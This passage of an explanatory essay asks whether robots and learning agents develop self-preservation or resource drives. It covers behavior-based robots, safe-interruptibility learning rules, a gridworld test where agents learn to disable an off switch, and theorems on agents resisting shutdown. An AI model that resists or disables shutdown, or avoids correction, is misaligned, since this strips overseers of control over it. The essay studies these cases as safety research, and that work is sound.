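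As a tortoise's battery ran down, its tubes amplified less, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer repelled one with a weak battery. Walter used this effect to make the tortoises recharge without a separate part for measuring the battery. He built a hutch with a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside. A charged tortoise would approach the lamp, turn away and go exploring. A tortoise with a weak battery would drive into the hutch toward the lamp, and the charger would hold it still until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again, and it would leave.

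Holland describes the fall in amplification as a quirk of the circuit. This drop led to recharging only because Walter put the lamp and the charger in the same place. If he had put the lamp at the top of a staircase, a tortoise with a weak battery would have driven to the staircase. Recharging was therefore a built-in drive, although it depended on the design of the hutch as well as the robot.

The recharging system may never have worked properly. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch from two different starting points, but Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle. A BBC newsreel claimed that Elsie ran home when her batteries began to fail, but Holland concluded from the film that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to produce a straight run. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp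 later set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger.

The tortoises also cleared obstacles from the floor, which was useful but looks less planned. When a tortoise's shell touched an obstacle, its two tubes began to pass signals back and forth about once a second. The tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was free, and couldn't respond to light during this time. It pushed aside obstacles that weren't too heavy on its way to a lamp, and after a while it had cleared the floor and sometimes lined the objects up against the wall. Walter thought this looked very sensible, but he attributed it to the interaction of simple reflexes. A clear floor does make lamps easier to reach, but the tortoise would have pushed the objects around in the same way if doing so had made the lamps harder to reach.

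### Robots that fought lamps for electricity

In the early 1990s, Luc Steels and the animal-behavior researcher David McFarland designed an artificial ecosystem in which robots had to compete for energy. Steels's laboratory in Brussels built it, and his 1994 paper *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes it.

The robots were small vehicles made of Lego, each with a pocket computer and rechargeable batteries. Their arena contained a charging station made of two disks on poles with a blue light on top. When a robot drove between the disks, it touched them with a rod above and a rod below, and its batteries started to charge. The arena also contained boxes with yellow lamps inside. The lamps drew current from the same supply as the charging station, and if all of them were fully on, they drained the supply. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly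 against its box, but the lamp slowly recovered.

Six behaviors ran at once:

- moving forward at a default speed
- backing away and turning after touching something
- steering away from obstacles that the infrared sensors detected
- turning toward blue light
- turning toward yellow light
- standing still while current was flowing into the batteries

Each behavior added a positive or negative amount to the speed of each motor, and each motor ran at the total. Steels presented this as an alternative to both subsumption and action selection, because no behavior blocked another. Constructor University, on a page about the same ecosystem, likewise describes the design as having no arbitration mechanism. The addition is the arbitration rule under the broader definition used here.

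Two internal quantities adjusted the attraction to the lights. Steels compared the first, EnergyDebt, to hunger. It rose as the battery ran down, and it strengthened the pull of blue light. In simplified form, the behavior made these changes to the motors:

right motor: + k × EnergyDebt × (blue light on the left − blue light on the right)

left motor: + k × EnergyDebt × (blue light on the right − blue light on the left)

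Here k is a constant. If the charging station is on the left, the right wheel speeds up and the left wheel slows down, so the robot turns toward the station. When the robot has no energy debt, both changes are zero.

The other quantity, EnergyDrain, did the same for yellow light. It rose when the robot needed energy and the station had little available, and it fell as the robot put out the lamps.

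Steels wrote no behavior for docking with the charger. A robot with low batteries zigzagged toward the blue light and often hit the side of the station. The touch behavior made it back away, and the light then attracted it again. Steels reported that the robot reliably ended up between the disks after one or more attempts. Once current flowed, the behavior for standing still canceled the default forward speed. As the batteries filled, they drew less current, the canceling effect weakened, and the robot drove off. It also drove off if the lamps took so much electricity that little reached the station.

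The robot had no behavior for attacking lamps either. When EnergyDrain was high, it headed for a yellow light with enough momentum to hit the box, which dimmed the lamp a little. Touching the box made the robot back away, but the light was still on, so it turned and hit the box again. This continued until the lamp was out or EnergyDrain had fallen so far that the infrared behavior steered the robot away before it reached the box. According to the Constructor University page, no one had programmed the number of bumps, and the robot hit a strong lamp more times than a weak one.

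Steels and his colleagues designed in the reason for this behavior, though a spectator would see a machine attacking its rivals to secure its power supply, which is close to what Omohundro predicted for advanced systems. They put the lamps on the same supply as the charger, made them dim when something hit them, and gave them a color that the robots could detect. They also made the robots attracted to that color, more strongly when energy was short. Steels gives WeakenCompetitor as an example of a quantity in his programming language. Only the sequence of movements emerged, in which the robots approached a lamp, hit it, retreated and did it again.

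Two changes to the arena would show that the robot had not worked out why the lamps were a problem. If one of the yellow lamps ran on a separate power supply, dimming it would gain the robot nothing, but a robot low on charge would still ram it. If a competing lamp were red, the robot would treat its box as an obstacle and steer around it while the lamp drained the charger, because the filters on its light sensors let through only blue or yellow light. A robot that had worked out the problem would leave the first lamp alone and ram the red one.

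Steels gave no survival statistics. He reported that the complete system had been shown to work with one robot as well as with two. He had intended to make it impossible for a robot to survive alone, so that one robot couldn't occupy the charger while another wore itself out knocking at lamps. Spectators who didn't know the design thought the robots were cooperating, but no one had explicitly programmed cooperation. The plan also allowed a charging robot to switch off the station's blue light so that an approaching robot couldn't find the station. This behavior would be excellent evidence of unprogrammed resource acquisition if a robot had discovered it by itself, but the designers thought of it and included it in the plan.

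*Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2009) describes later robots that turn organic material, such as plants or insects, into electricity for moving, sensing and computing. The project's stated aim was a robot that collects its own energy, so this drive was also built in.

### A simulated animal with predators

The Brussels robots could do very little besides drive around, which was typical. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, argued that robots were useful for testing how a machine chooses its actions but could handle only simple surroundings and a few possible actions. He therefore wrote a computer simulation of a small animal that faced much harder problems, and he tested Maes's network in it.

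The animal has to find water and three kinds of food, escape from cats and birds of prey, and avoid cliffs, poison, extreme temperatures and herds of larger animals. It also has to keep clean, get back to its den before dark and find mates. It usually misidentifies anything that is not right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies. Animals that live longer generally score higher, but they get no points for survival itself.

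Tyrrell's best controller extended an earlier design by Rosenblatt and David Payton. All its parts run in parallel and pass activation down through a network, and it makes no decision until the activation reaches the individual actions. This lets it choose a compromise, such as a direction that leads toward food and away from a predator.

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson later tried a different kind of controller in the same simulation. It checks a short list of drives in order of priority, then concentrates on one, ignoring much of the other information until something urgent interrupts. How she developed it is more relevant here than the final comparison.

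Bryson's first version only looked for mates, courted them and mated. On average, the animal lived for less than half a day and mated slightly more than twice, which already beat Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Bryson then added behaviors for fleeing, returning home, looking around for predators, using food and water, and sleeping. These raised the score to about 65% of that of Tyrrell's best controller. She then watched the animal step by step to find out what was still going wrong. Cats were killing it while it stood frozen, so she stopped it from freezing when a cat was near. It explored so far that it couldn't find its den at nightfall, so she added a rule that turned it toward home when it was getting lost. It fell off cliffs while chasing mates, so she changed how it chose a direction.

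Some problems had no simple fix. An animal that fled from every possible predator hardly ever mated, while one that ignored them died early. Bryson ran 4,400 trials with random values for six thresholds, which determined when the animal watched for or fled from predators, sought shelter and avoided dangerous places. She retested the best sets of values and kept the winner, which raised the average score by 25%. After some final changes, the two controllers had these average scores:

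| World | Bryson, normal food | Tyrrell, normal food | Bryson, scarce food | Tyrrell, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Less reliable navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

The standard errors were all below 0.25. Bryson's controller did better in three of the four worlds, and its advantage in those worlds was larger when food was scarce. With normal food, the difference across all four worlds together was not statistically significant.

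The mating-only animal comes close to a direct test of Thorstad's distinction between usefulness and pursuit. It was built around one goal, and staying alive was extremely useful for that goal, since later versions that protected themselves mated several times as often. Yet the first version did nothing to protect itself. It could not predict that a cat would end its chances of mating, and it had no process that could have changed its rules. Bryson recognized that survival would help the animal mate, and she added the protective behaviors one at a time.

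The thresholds are a partial exception. Bryson wrote the rule for fleeing, but a search that scored only matings set the level of danger that triggered it. The search therefore selected for some caution because it increased matings, but less than would have kept the animal safest.

Architecture also seems to have mattered less than the list of behaviors. Switching from a fully parallel controller to one that focuses on a single drive changed the score in the standard world by about one mating when food was plentiful, and by about three when it was scarce. Adding and tuning protective behaviors within one architecture changed it by about seven.

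### Robots with two needs

Researchers have also measured survival in physical robots, usually with just two needs. Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, put a Lego robot on a floor of 20 tiles. The robot had a simulated metabolism separate from its real battery. Two tiles darkened toward the center, and the robot "ate" there by filling a store of "potential energy". Two others brightened toward the center, and it "digested" there by converting that store into usable energy. The other 16 were gray. The robot "died" when its usable energy reached zero, which would take less than nine minutes if it never reloaded.

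The researchers compared two ways of choosing between wandering, avoiding obstacles and the two kinds of reloading. A winner-takes-all controller always ran the action with the highest urgency. The other imitated the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that may help animals choose actions. It fed some activation back to the current action, so the robot tended to continue with it. The researchers tuned both controllers by hand. All 19 runs met the criterion for success, which was to last more than an hour.

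In a further experiment, the robots could also rest, which used energy at half the usual rate. With this option, the robot with the basal-ganglia controller rested for longer at a time than the winner-takes-all robot and took about 18% less energy from the dark tiles, even though the tiles never ran out. It still kept its energy store fuller.

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used a small humanoid robot, Nao, that needed food and drink, represented by red and green balls on the walls of an arena. The robot had a deficit for each need, from 0 to 100, and died if either reached 100. Both deficits started at 20, and the robot had three minutes and 20 seconds to find both food and drink. Each "bite" reduced the corresponding deficit by 10, and the balls never ran out.

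The strength of each motivation followed a simple formula:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The cue is the apparent size of the largest suitable ball in view, and α determines how much the cue matters. The researchers ran four versions ten times each. Three had a fixed α, and in the fourth a simulated pleasure hormone raised α after the robot began to eat or drink. In an easy arena with four balls of each color, the robot survived all 40 six-minute runs. Average discomfort, which combines the two deficits, fell as α rose, from 49.8 at 0.1 to 33.3 at 0.35 and 27.1 at 0.6. With the hormone, it was 39.7.

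The researchers then placed a box in the middle of the arena and put the food and drink in separate areas. At the lowest value of α, the robot almost always died, because it stopped eating or drinking too soon. At the highest value, it died more often than at the middle one. The best setting therefore depended on the arena, and a robot with a fixed α could not detect that its setting was causing its death.

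### Why a satisfied drive stops gathering

In all these robots, the urge to gather energy weakens as the robot gets more of it. Girard and colleagues published their formulas, so we can work out when their winner-takes-all robot would stop. On the darkest part of a tile, with nothing touching the bumpers, the two competing urgencies are:

reload = 3 × (1 − store)

wander = 0.5 × (1 − store) + 0.7 × (1 − energy)

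Both the store and the usable energy range from 0 to 1. Suppose the usable energy is 0.6. When the store is half full, reloading scores 1.5 and wandering scores 0.53, so the robot stays. At 80% full, the scores are 0.6 and 0.38, so it still stays. At 90%, they are 0.3 and 0.33, and the robot drives away. When the store is full, the urgency to reload is zero, however much food is left on the tile.

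Lewis and Cañamero's formula has the same effect. We can rewrite it as deficit × (1 + α × cue), so when the deficit is zero, the motivation is zero, even if the robot is right in front of a large red ball.

*Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, applies the same principle to a simulated agent that learns. Each internal variable has a set point, and the drive is proportional to the difference between the set point and the current level. Above the set point, the agent has an excess instead of a deficit. If a variable goes too far beyond its limits in either direction, the agent stops operating. The value of eating also falls as the agent fills up. *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* extends this kind of control by having a robot adjust its motivation to how plentiful food was. The paper reports that this made the robot behave more economically when conditions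 allowed.

Omohundro's chess robot has no such limit, because another win always adds value, however much computing power the robot already has. A robot with a fading drive regulates the energy level itself, so it has nothing to correct once its battery is full.

This limit comes from the formula, not from the lack of a central goal. A behavior-based robot can also be built to gather without limit. Herbert had no drive that faded and no way to count its cans, so it would presumably have kept bringing them home as long as it could find them. A planner whose goal is a battery at least 80% full would have no direct reason to gather more once it reached that level, although it might try to secure a supply for later.

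Fading drives also keep a robot from gathering too much energy, which is as dangerous as gathering too little when the robot has to eat in one place and digest in another. Girard and colleagues noted that if such a robot kept reloading when its store was full, it would waste usable energy, and the feedback supporting its current action could keep it there until it died.

### Did any of them go beyond their designs?

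None of the robots described here built up a reserve beyond the needs its designer had given it. The closest case is what Lewis and Cañamero call opportunism, in which a robot goes after a resource other than the one it needs most. For example, if its thirst is 30 and its hunger is 20, and it can see a food ball but no drink, it eats first when α × cue is more than 0.5. This can be useful if food is hard to find later, and the researchers measured how often robots did it. But the nearby ball amplifies existing hunger. The robot doesn't estimate future shortages, and it stops eating once it is full.

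The robots also could not store a surplus. Their batteries had limited capacity, the simulated stores had maximum levels, and none of the robots could carry a spare battery or hide food. Their failure to hoard is therefore weak evidence of how they would have behaved if they could.

The best evidence about threats comes from Bryson's unfinished controllers, which faced dangers they had no suitable rules for. The animals died without improvising a defense, and Bryson then wrote another rule. None of the experiments with physical robots introduced an unfamiliar threat or tested whether the robot would resist being switched off.

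Some robots did survive or reach their targets in ways that nobody had explicitly programmed. The docking in Brussels is the clearest example. Girard and colleagues reported another, which they described as a less intuitive benefit of their basal-ganglia controller. Its feedback began to build up as the robot reached the edge of a tile, so the robot usually stopped near the center, where it could reload fastest. The winner-takes-all robot often overshot. In both cases, though, the robot found a better way to do something it already had a drive to do, rather than acquiring a new drive because it would be useful.

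None of these studies tested whether robots would acquire resources without being programmed to. The researchers supplied the drives for energy, food or safety as part of the experiment, then examined whether a mechanism could keep a robot alive or which of two mechanisms did it better. Because they didn't look for unprogrammed drives, the absence of such drives in their results is weak evidence that they can't occur.

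A proper test would leave out something useful. For example, an experimenter could remove the Brussels robots' attraction to yellow light and see whether they ever began to attack the lamps. With Steels's program, a robot might hit a lamp by accident and receive more current afterward, but nothing in the controller would make it more likely to hit the lamp again. For that, the controller would have to change in response to results, through learning or through selection over many generations, and the programs that kept these robots charged did not change during a run.

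## Did they hold on to goals or resist being interrupted?

Several behavior-based robots stuck with an activity, and several could resume a task after a disturbance. None of the robots described so far showed the tendency that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, which is to act to stop others from changing one's goals. Sticking with an activity or resuming a task can look like that tendency to an observer, but both have simpler causes.

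### Sticking with an activity

A robot with two needs can spend all its time traveling between the places where it meets them. Suppose a robot needs food and water, which are 20 seconds apart. Hunger and thirst each rise by one point a second, and the robot dies if either reaches 100. While it eats, hunger instead falls by five points a second, and thirst falls at the same rate while it drinks. The robot always attends to the greater need, and it starts at the food with hunger and thirst both at 50.

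After one second of eating, hunger is 45 and thirst is 51, so the robot leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 65 and thirst at 71. Two seconds of drinking lower thirst to 61, but hunger is now 67, so the robot goes back to the food. It dies of thirst on its third trip.

Roboticists call this dithering, and a common remedy is a bonus for the current activity. If the robot adds 30 points to the need it is already serving, it eats for six seconds before it leaves and then drinks for twelve. Neither need goes above 76, and the robot can keep going indefinitely. With a bonus of 80, the robot stays at the food until its thirst reaches 81 and dies one second before reaching the water.

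Brooks faced the same problem with Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors. His group wanted it to explore planets for days without commands. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, he wrote that such a robot should appear to an observer to have "coherence of action and goals". His remedy was a set of artificial hormones. Sensor-reading modules raised the level of conditions with names like "drowsiness" and "panic", on a scale from 0 to 15. By default, each level then fell by a twelfth of a point per second, so panic at its maximum level took three minutes to wear off. The levels determined the amounts of hormones such as "adrenaline", which made some behaviors more likely to switch on. After walking over rough ground, for example, Attila was much more likely to become "fearful" when something touched its whiskers.

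Attila's behaviors also had some hysteresis, so a behavior that had switched on did not switch off as soon as its activation fell below the threshold. A programmer could even make a condition increase by itself once it passed a certain level, so that it rose to its maximum and stayed there. A robot in that state might look very determined, but only because the condition's value stayed high.

Balkenius, in *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents*, argued against Brooks and Maes that large collections of behaviors need central control, because one part of a robot can't look for food while another part dances. This control would activate some behaviors and shut off others. It might consist only of the way the behaviors interact, so a robot can choose among its behaviors centrally without having a central goal.

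All these remedies keep the robot's other activities from interrupting the current one, but they don't stop people from interrupting it. An engineer could set the feeding robot's bonus to zero while it was eating, and it would go back to dithering.

### Resuming a task

Herbert, Connell's can-collecting robot, could resume its work without remembering what it had been doing. Each step changed the robot's situation in a way that triggered the next. Its laser-based can finder drove it until its arm was in front of a can, but didn't send the arm a message. The modules controlling the arm monitored the wheels and started the reach when the wheels stopped turning. Reaching brought the fingers to either side of the can, the can broke an infrared beam between them, and the hand closed.

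Interfering with this sequence only changed which step came next. If a person took the can out of Herbert's hand, the hand would be empty, so the rules for the outbound trip would apply and Herbert would go looking for another can. It would have done the same after delivering the can, because nothing in Herbert distinguished the two cases.

This method works only while the surroundings provide the right triggers. If someone had carried Herbert to a different floor, it would still have turned left at southbound doors, wherever they led.

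Toto could hold on to a destination through a disturbance because the robot stored it. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Matarić, 1990) describes Toto's three layers. The lowest followed walls and other boundaries using simple reflexes, the middle one detected landmarks as the robot moved, and the top one built the map by linking the modules for neighboring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, activation spread from its module through these links, which gave Toto the shortest route from wherever it was, measured by either distance or number of landmarks.

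Toto never stored a complete route, so it had none to abandon when something went wrong. If it couldn't get through, it updated its map and found another way. Matarić later added ways for it to work out its position again after getting lost. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, with a marker on the robot's base tracing its path across the floor tiles.

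If someone carried both robots to another part of the building, Toto would still have the same destination once it had worked out where it was, while Herbert would do whatever its new surroundings triggered. Toto's persistence therefore came from something inside the robot. But a person could easily replace Toto's destination by pressing a button.

A system can also fail to switch tasks for reasons other than protecting the old one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that language-model agents working on websites often kept acting on outdated assumptions after a user changed the task. It attributes this to the agents keeping poor track of the situation and of what the user now wanted.

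### Did these robots have goals at all?

David McFarland, the animal-behavior researcher who helped design the Brussels ecosystem, distinguished between achieving a goal, seeking it and being directed by it. A goal-achieving system changes its behavior when it arrives at the goal, but whether it gets there depends largely on circumstances. Herbert's hand, which closed on whatever came between its fingers, was such a system. A goal-seeking system tends toward an end state that no part of it represents. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl does this, as did the Lego robots in Brussels when they bumped their way into the charger. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behavior, as Toto's active landmark did.

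In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate among scientists and philosophers, McFarland questioned whether the study of animal behavior had any use for the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behavior. Alan Montefiore argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts, so they must be important for understanding people. That is a reasonable defense of applying the concepts to people, but it gives little reason to apply them to a robot that has no language.

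The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a defense that suits robots better. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel thought a system could be goal-directed without representing its goal. It had to be able to reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and to compensate for disturbances along the way. The human body does this when it keeps the blood at about 90% water. Nagel added another condition to exclude the marble, which only follows a simple physical law, but Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure.

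The Lego robots would probably pass Nagel's behavioral test for goal-directedness, since they reached the charger from many directions and after several collisions. Nagel judged by behavior partly because we can't observe the program that controls an organism. Okasha replies that how we recognize a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Nagel's reason is even weaker for robots, because an engineer can read the program.

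Okasha also discusses an example that helps identify what a machine persistently seeks. The philosopher Larry Wright described plankton that move up and down in the water to stay at a constant light level, which an experimenter could confirm with artificial lights. The behavior evolved for a different benefit, which Okasha thinks is probably avoiding predators. Walter's tortoises likewise persistently sought lamps rather than electricity.

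The two sides disagree about which machines should be described as having goals, but that doesn't affect the answer about instrumental convergence. Nagel's persistence is the weak form of goal persistence, and McFarland's strictest category requires only that a represented goal guide behavior. A machine could meet both criteria and still not resist when someone replaced its goal.

### Guarding a goal against change

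A robot would have to represent the possibility that someone might change its goal in order to guard that goal by reasoning. Of these robots, Toto came closest to representing a goal, but its map of walls, corridors and cluttered areas did not include the panel of buttons that people used to choose its destination. Maes's network shielded its "protected goals" only from the robot's own modules, and would stop protecting a goal if a programmer deleted it.

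Attila's lowest-level behavior, called sleep, shut down the motors and active sensors to save power when the battery voltage fell. Brooks's group built this in, and the robot had no process for working out whether shutting down had any disadvantages. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would accept a shutdown only if it expected to win more games as a result.

Some of these robots would have appeared to resist being switched off. Allen moved away from anything that came too close, so it would presumably have moved away from an engineer reaching for its switch. But it would also have moved away from an engineer coming to charge its battery, and it would have stayed where it was if someone had cut its power by remote control. Anyone who tests a robot for resistance to shutdown needs comparisons like these to distinguish self-preservation from simple avoidance of nearby objects.

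Scott Alexander made a similar observation in a 2011 thought experiment, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. The robot moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An observer would conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector that produces a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram every time and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to get rid of the blue.

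Next, someone fits a lens that inverts the colors, so the robot starts shooting at yellow things. The robot would shoot at this person if they were wearing blue, but its program contains no instruction to prevent the change or correct for it afterward, so it does neither. Alexander called the robot a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The people who built it were the ones with the goal of destroying blue things.

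Alexander also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module. This module understands holograms and lenses, and it may be horrified that the robot now shoots yellow things, but it has no control over the laser. The example shows that a machine can contain a lot of intelligence without protecting the purpose that observers see in it. But Alexander gets this result by stipulating that the intelligent part can't affect what the robot does. If the module could aim the laser, we could no longer predict from the original program how the robot would respond to the lens.

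In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves the same way but has a goal and can predict the effects of its actions. It represents the world as a grid of colored cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its color, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. Another commenter pointed out that if its utility function didn't require the grid to match reality, the robot might reduce the blue in its grid by altering its own camera. It might therefore prefer to have the lens. A utility function gives a machine a reason to protect something, but it may not be what the designers cared about.

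### Learning to avoid the operator

Robots that learn can come to avoid interruption even if they have no concept of an off switch. In the 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sought a reinforcement-learning agent that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They found that whether an agent met this goal depended on its learning rule.

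Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both store an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action toward a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + γ × value of the best available next action

Sarsa: target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The two rules differ when the robot's next action is not the one it rates highest, for instance because an operator has overridden the robot.

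Suppose a warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns 6 points, or go out to the yard. In the yard, it can carry in a delivery for 10 points or turn back and earn nothing. Half the time, the operator sees a truck coming and makes the robot turn back. We assume no discounting (γ = 1) and no random exploration.

The Q-learning robot values the yard at 10, because carrying in the delivery is still the best action there. It records the forced retreats as a different action, which is worth 0. The Sarsa robot averages the two outcomes, so it values the yard at (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5. That is less than the 6 it gets for staying inside, so it learns to stay inside, where the operator never overrides it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change to Sarsa removes the problem. The robot updates its estimate with the action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one the operator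 forced on it.

The result also depends on how the operator intervenes. If the operator freezes the robot in the yard instead of making it turn back, the robot has chosen to carry in the delivery and received no reward, so even Q-learning lowers its estimate of the value of carrying.

| Learning rule | What the operator does | Value of the yard | Value of staying inside | What the robot learns to do |
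|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Makes it turn back | 10 | 6 | Go to the yard |
| Sarsa | Makes it turn back | 5 | 6 | Stay inside |
| Modified Sarsa | Makes it turn back | 10 | 6 | Go to the yard |
| Q-learning | Freezes it | 5 | 6 | Stay inside |

Selection has given the robots that stay inside a tendency to avoid the yard. They would avoid it in the same way if loose gravel, rather than the operator, had stopped them half the time.

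This matters for behavior-based robots because designers can use the same kinds of learning rule to train a robot to choose which behavior should take control. A robot that compares all its options by predicted reward does have something close to a central goal. But the Q-learning and Sarsa robots in the first two rows have the same reward, options and operator, and differ only in their learning rule, yet only one comes to avoid interruption.

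*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called the work a new approach to corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of learners, notes that Q-learning qualifies for the guarantee only if the agent explores enough. The operator also can't interrupt the agent all the time from the start, because it would never learn what its own choices were worth, but the chance that an interruption takes effect can rise toward certainty as the agent learns.

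### The off-switch test

A year after Orseau and Armstrong's paper, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built a small test of the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A simulated agent on a grid earned 50 points for reaching a goal cell and lost one point for every step. The shorter route went through a cell that interrupted the agent half the time and held it there until the episode ended, after as many as 100 steps. The agent could also take a longer route over a button that disabled the interruptions.

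If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 15, an agent that goes straight to the goal scores 40 when nothing stops it and −100 when the cell traps it, an average of −30. An agent that presses the button first scores 35 every time, so the visible reward strongly favors disabling the off switch. The researchers judged the agents by a second score, hidden from the agents, that matched the reward only in episodes without an interruption. In those episodes, the direct route scores 40 and the detour 35, so a safely interruptible agent should leave the button alone.

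Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent learning systems, A2C and Rainbow, on this problem and several others in which the visible reward left out part of what the designers wanted. With some tuning, both systems learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. The researchers had expected this because neither system had a mechanism for dealing with such problems.

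Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, but Orseau and Armstrong's result does not apply to this test. Their result assumes that the operator overrides the agent's action, whereas the cell in this test traps the agent whatever it does, like the operator who freezes the warehouse robot. Other proposals included letting an interrupted episode continue in simulation and keeping the agent uncertain about its true reward.

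### From learning rules to stop mechanisms

Safe interruptibility deals with what an agent learns from being interrupted, not with an agent that can predict a shutdown before it has ever experienced one. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the governance of AI agents, distinguishes AI from ordinary machines by this ability to model and defeat the stop mechanism. It cites three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting some modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Leike and colleagues had noted a simple version of this problem. If shutdown is worth exactly zero, an agent that expects a positive future reward does better by avoiding shutdown, and one that expects a negative reward does better by seeking it.

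*The Law of Stop* also describes a 2026 proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to build an AI whose primary goal is to be switched off, rather than one that tolerates being switched off.

Another approach is to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't affect them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this, and also says that whoever controls the system should reverse what the agent has already done where necessary. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says that overseers must keep track of every process an agent has started or delegated to other agents, so that they can stop those too. It also calls for a safe way to resume the work if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted.

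## Can self-preservation appear when nobody programs it?

Artificial evolution has produced robots that return to a charger and robots that avoid revealing food to competitors, although nobody programmed either behavior and the fitness score did not directly reward either one. These robots did not arrive at their behavior by reasoning. For a robot that does calculate whether recharging is worthwhile, the result sometimes favors letting the battery die.

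### The argument that machines have no reason to survive

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, goals that evolution built into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

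The essay's animal examples support only part of this. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone, so an intelligent animal doesn't have to try to dominate others. But both still look for food and run from danger, so the examples don't show intelligence without self-preservation.

In an online debate that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a machine can protect itself without an instinct to do so. He argued that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee has the same reason to prevent a shutdown as Omohundro's chess robot. LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the goal, and that instrumental subgoals influence behavior much less than built-in objectives do. Russell's argument applies to a machine that compares outcomes, while the essay's argument is about selection, so researchers can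 test the essay's argument on much simpler machines.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, doesn't expect AI systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who researches AI safety, thinks competition between developers already creates this kind of selection. Boudry instead compares AI development to domesticating animals, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and favor the friendly and obedient ones.

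If domestication is safe in this way, then self-preservation should not appear when a person chooses the score and the score leaves survival out.

### A robot that evolved to recharge

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada tested whether a physical robot would discover a charger and learn to use it if its fitness function rewarded only driving.

The robot was a Khepera, a disk 55 millimeters across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detected nearby walls. It drove around a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimeters in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, over a black patch of floor that represented the charger. The robot's simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, on a full charge and refilled at once when the robot crossed the patch. The researchers estimated that the experiment would have taken about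 six years with the robot's real battery.

A small neural network drove the robot. Its twelve inputs were eight wall sensors, two light sensors, a floor-brightness sensor and the battery level. These fed five hidden units, which also received their own previous values, giving the network a short memory. Two outputs set the wheel speeds. An evolutionary algorithm chose the network's 102 parameters, which stayed fixed while the robot ran. Each generation had 100 different networks, all tested on the same physical robot.

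At each step the robot earned:

score = V × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, from 0 to 1, and i is the reading of the most active wall sensor, which approaches 1 as the robot gets close to a wall. The robot earned no points on the black patch. The run ended when the battery was flat or after 150 steps, whichever came first. The program then divided the total points by 150.

This formula contains no term for the battery, the light or the charger. Floreano and Mondada pointed out that a robot could score reasonably well without going anywhere, by spinning on the spot far from the walls.

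Recharging can raise a robot's score because the program always divides the total points by 150. A robot that never recharges gets 50 steps, so even a perfect score at every step gives it only 50/150, or a third of the possible total. One visit to the charger raises the limit to about two thirds, and two visits raise it to nearly the whole. Each visit takes a few steps that earn no points but allows up to 50 more steps of driving. In practice, the robot's speed and the cramped arena limit the highest achievable score to about 0.7, but a robot that recharges can still score higher than one that doesn't.

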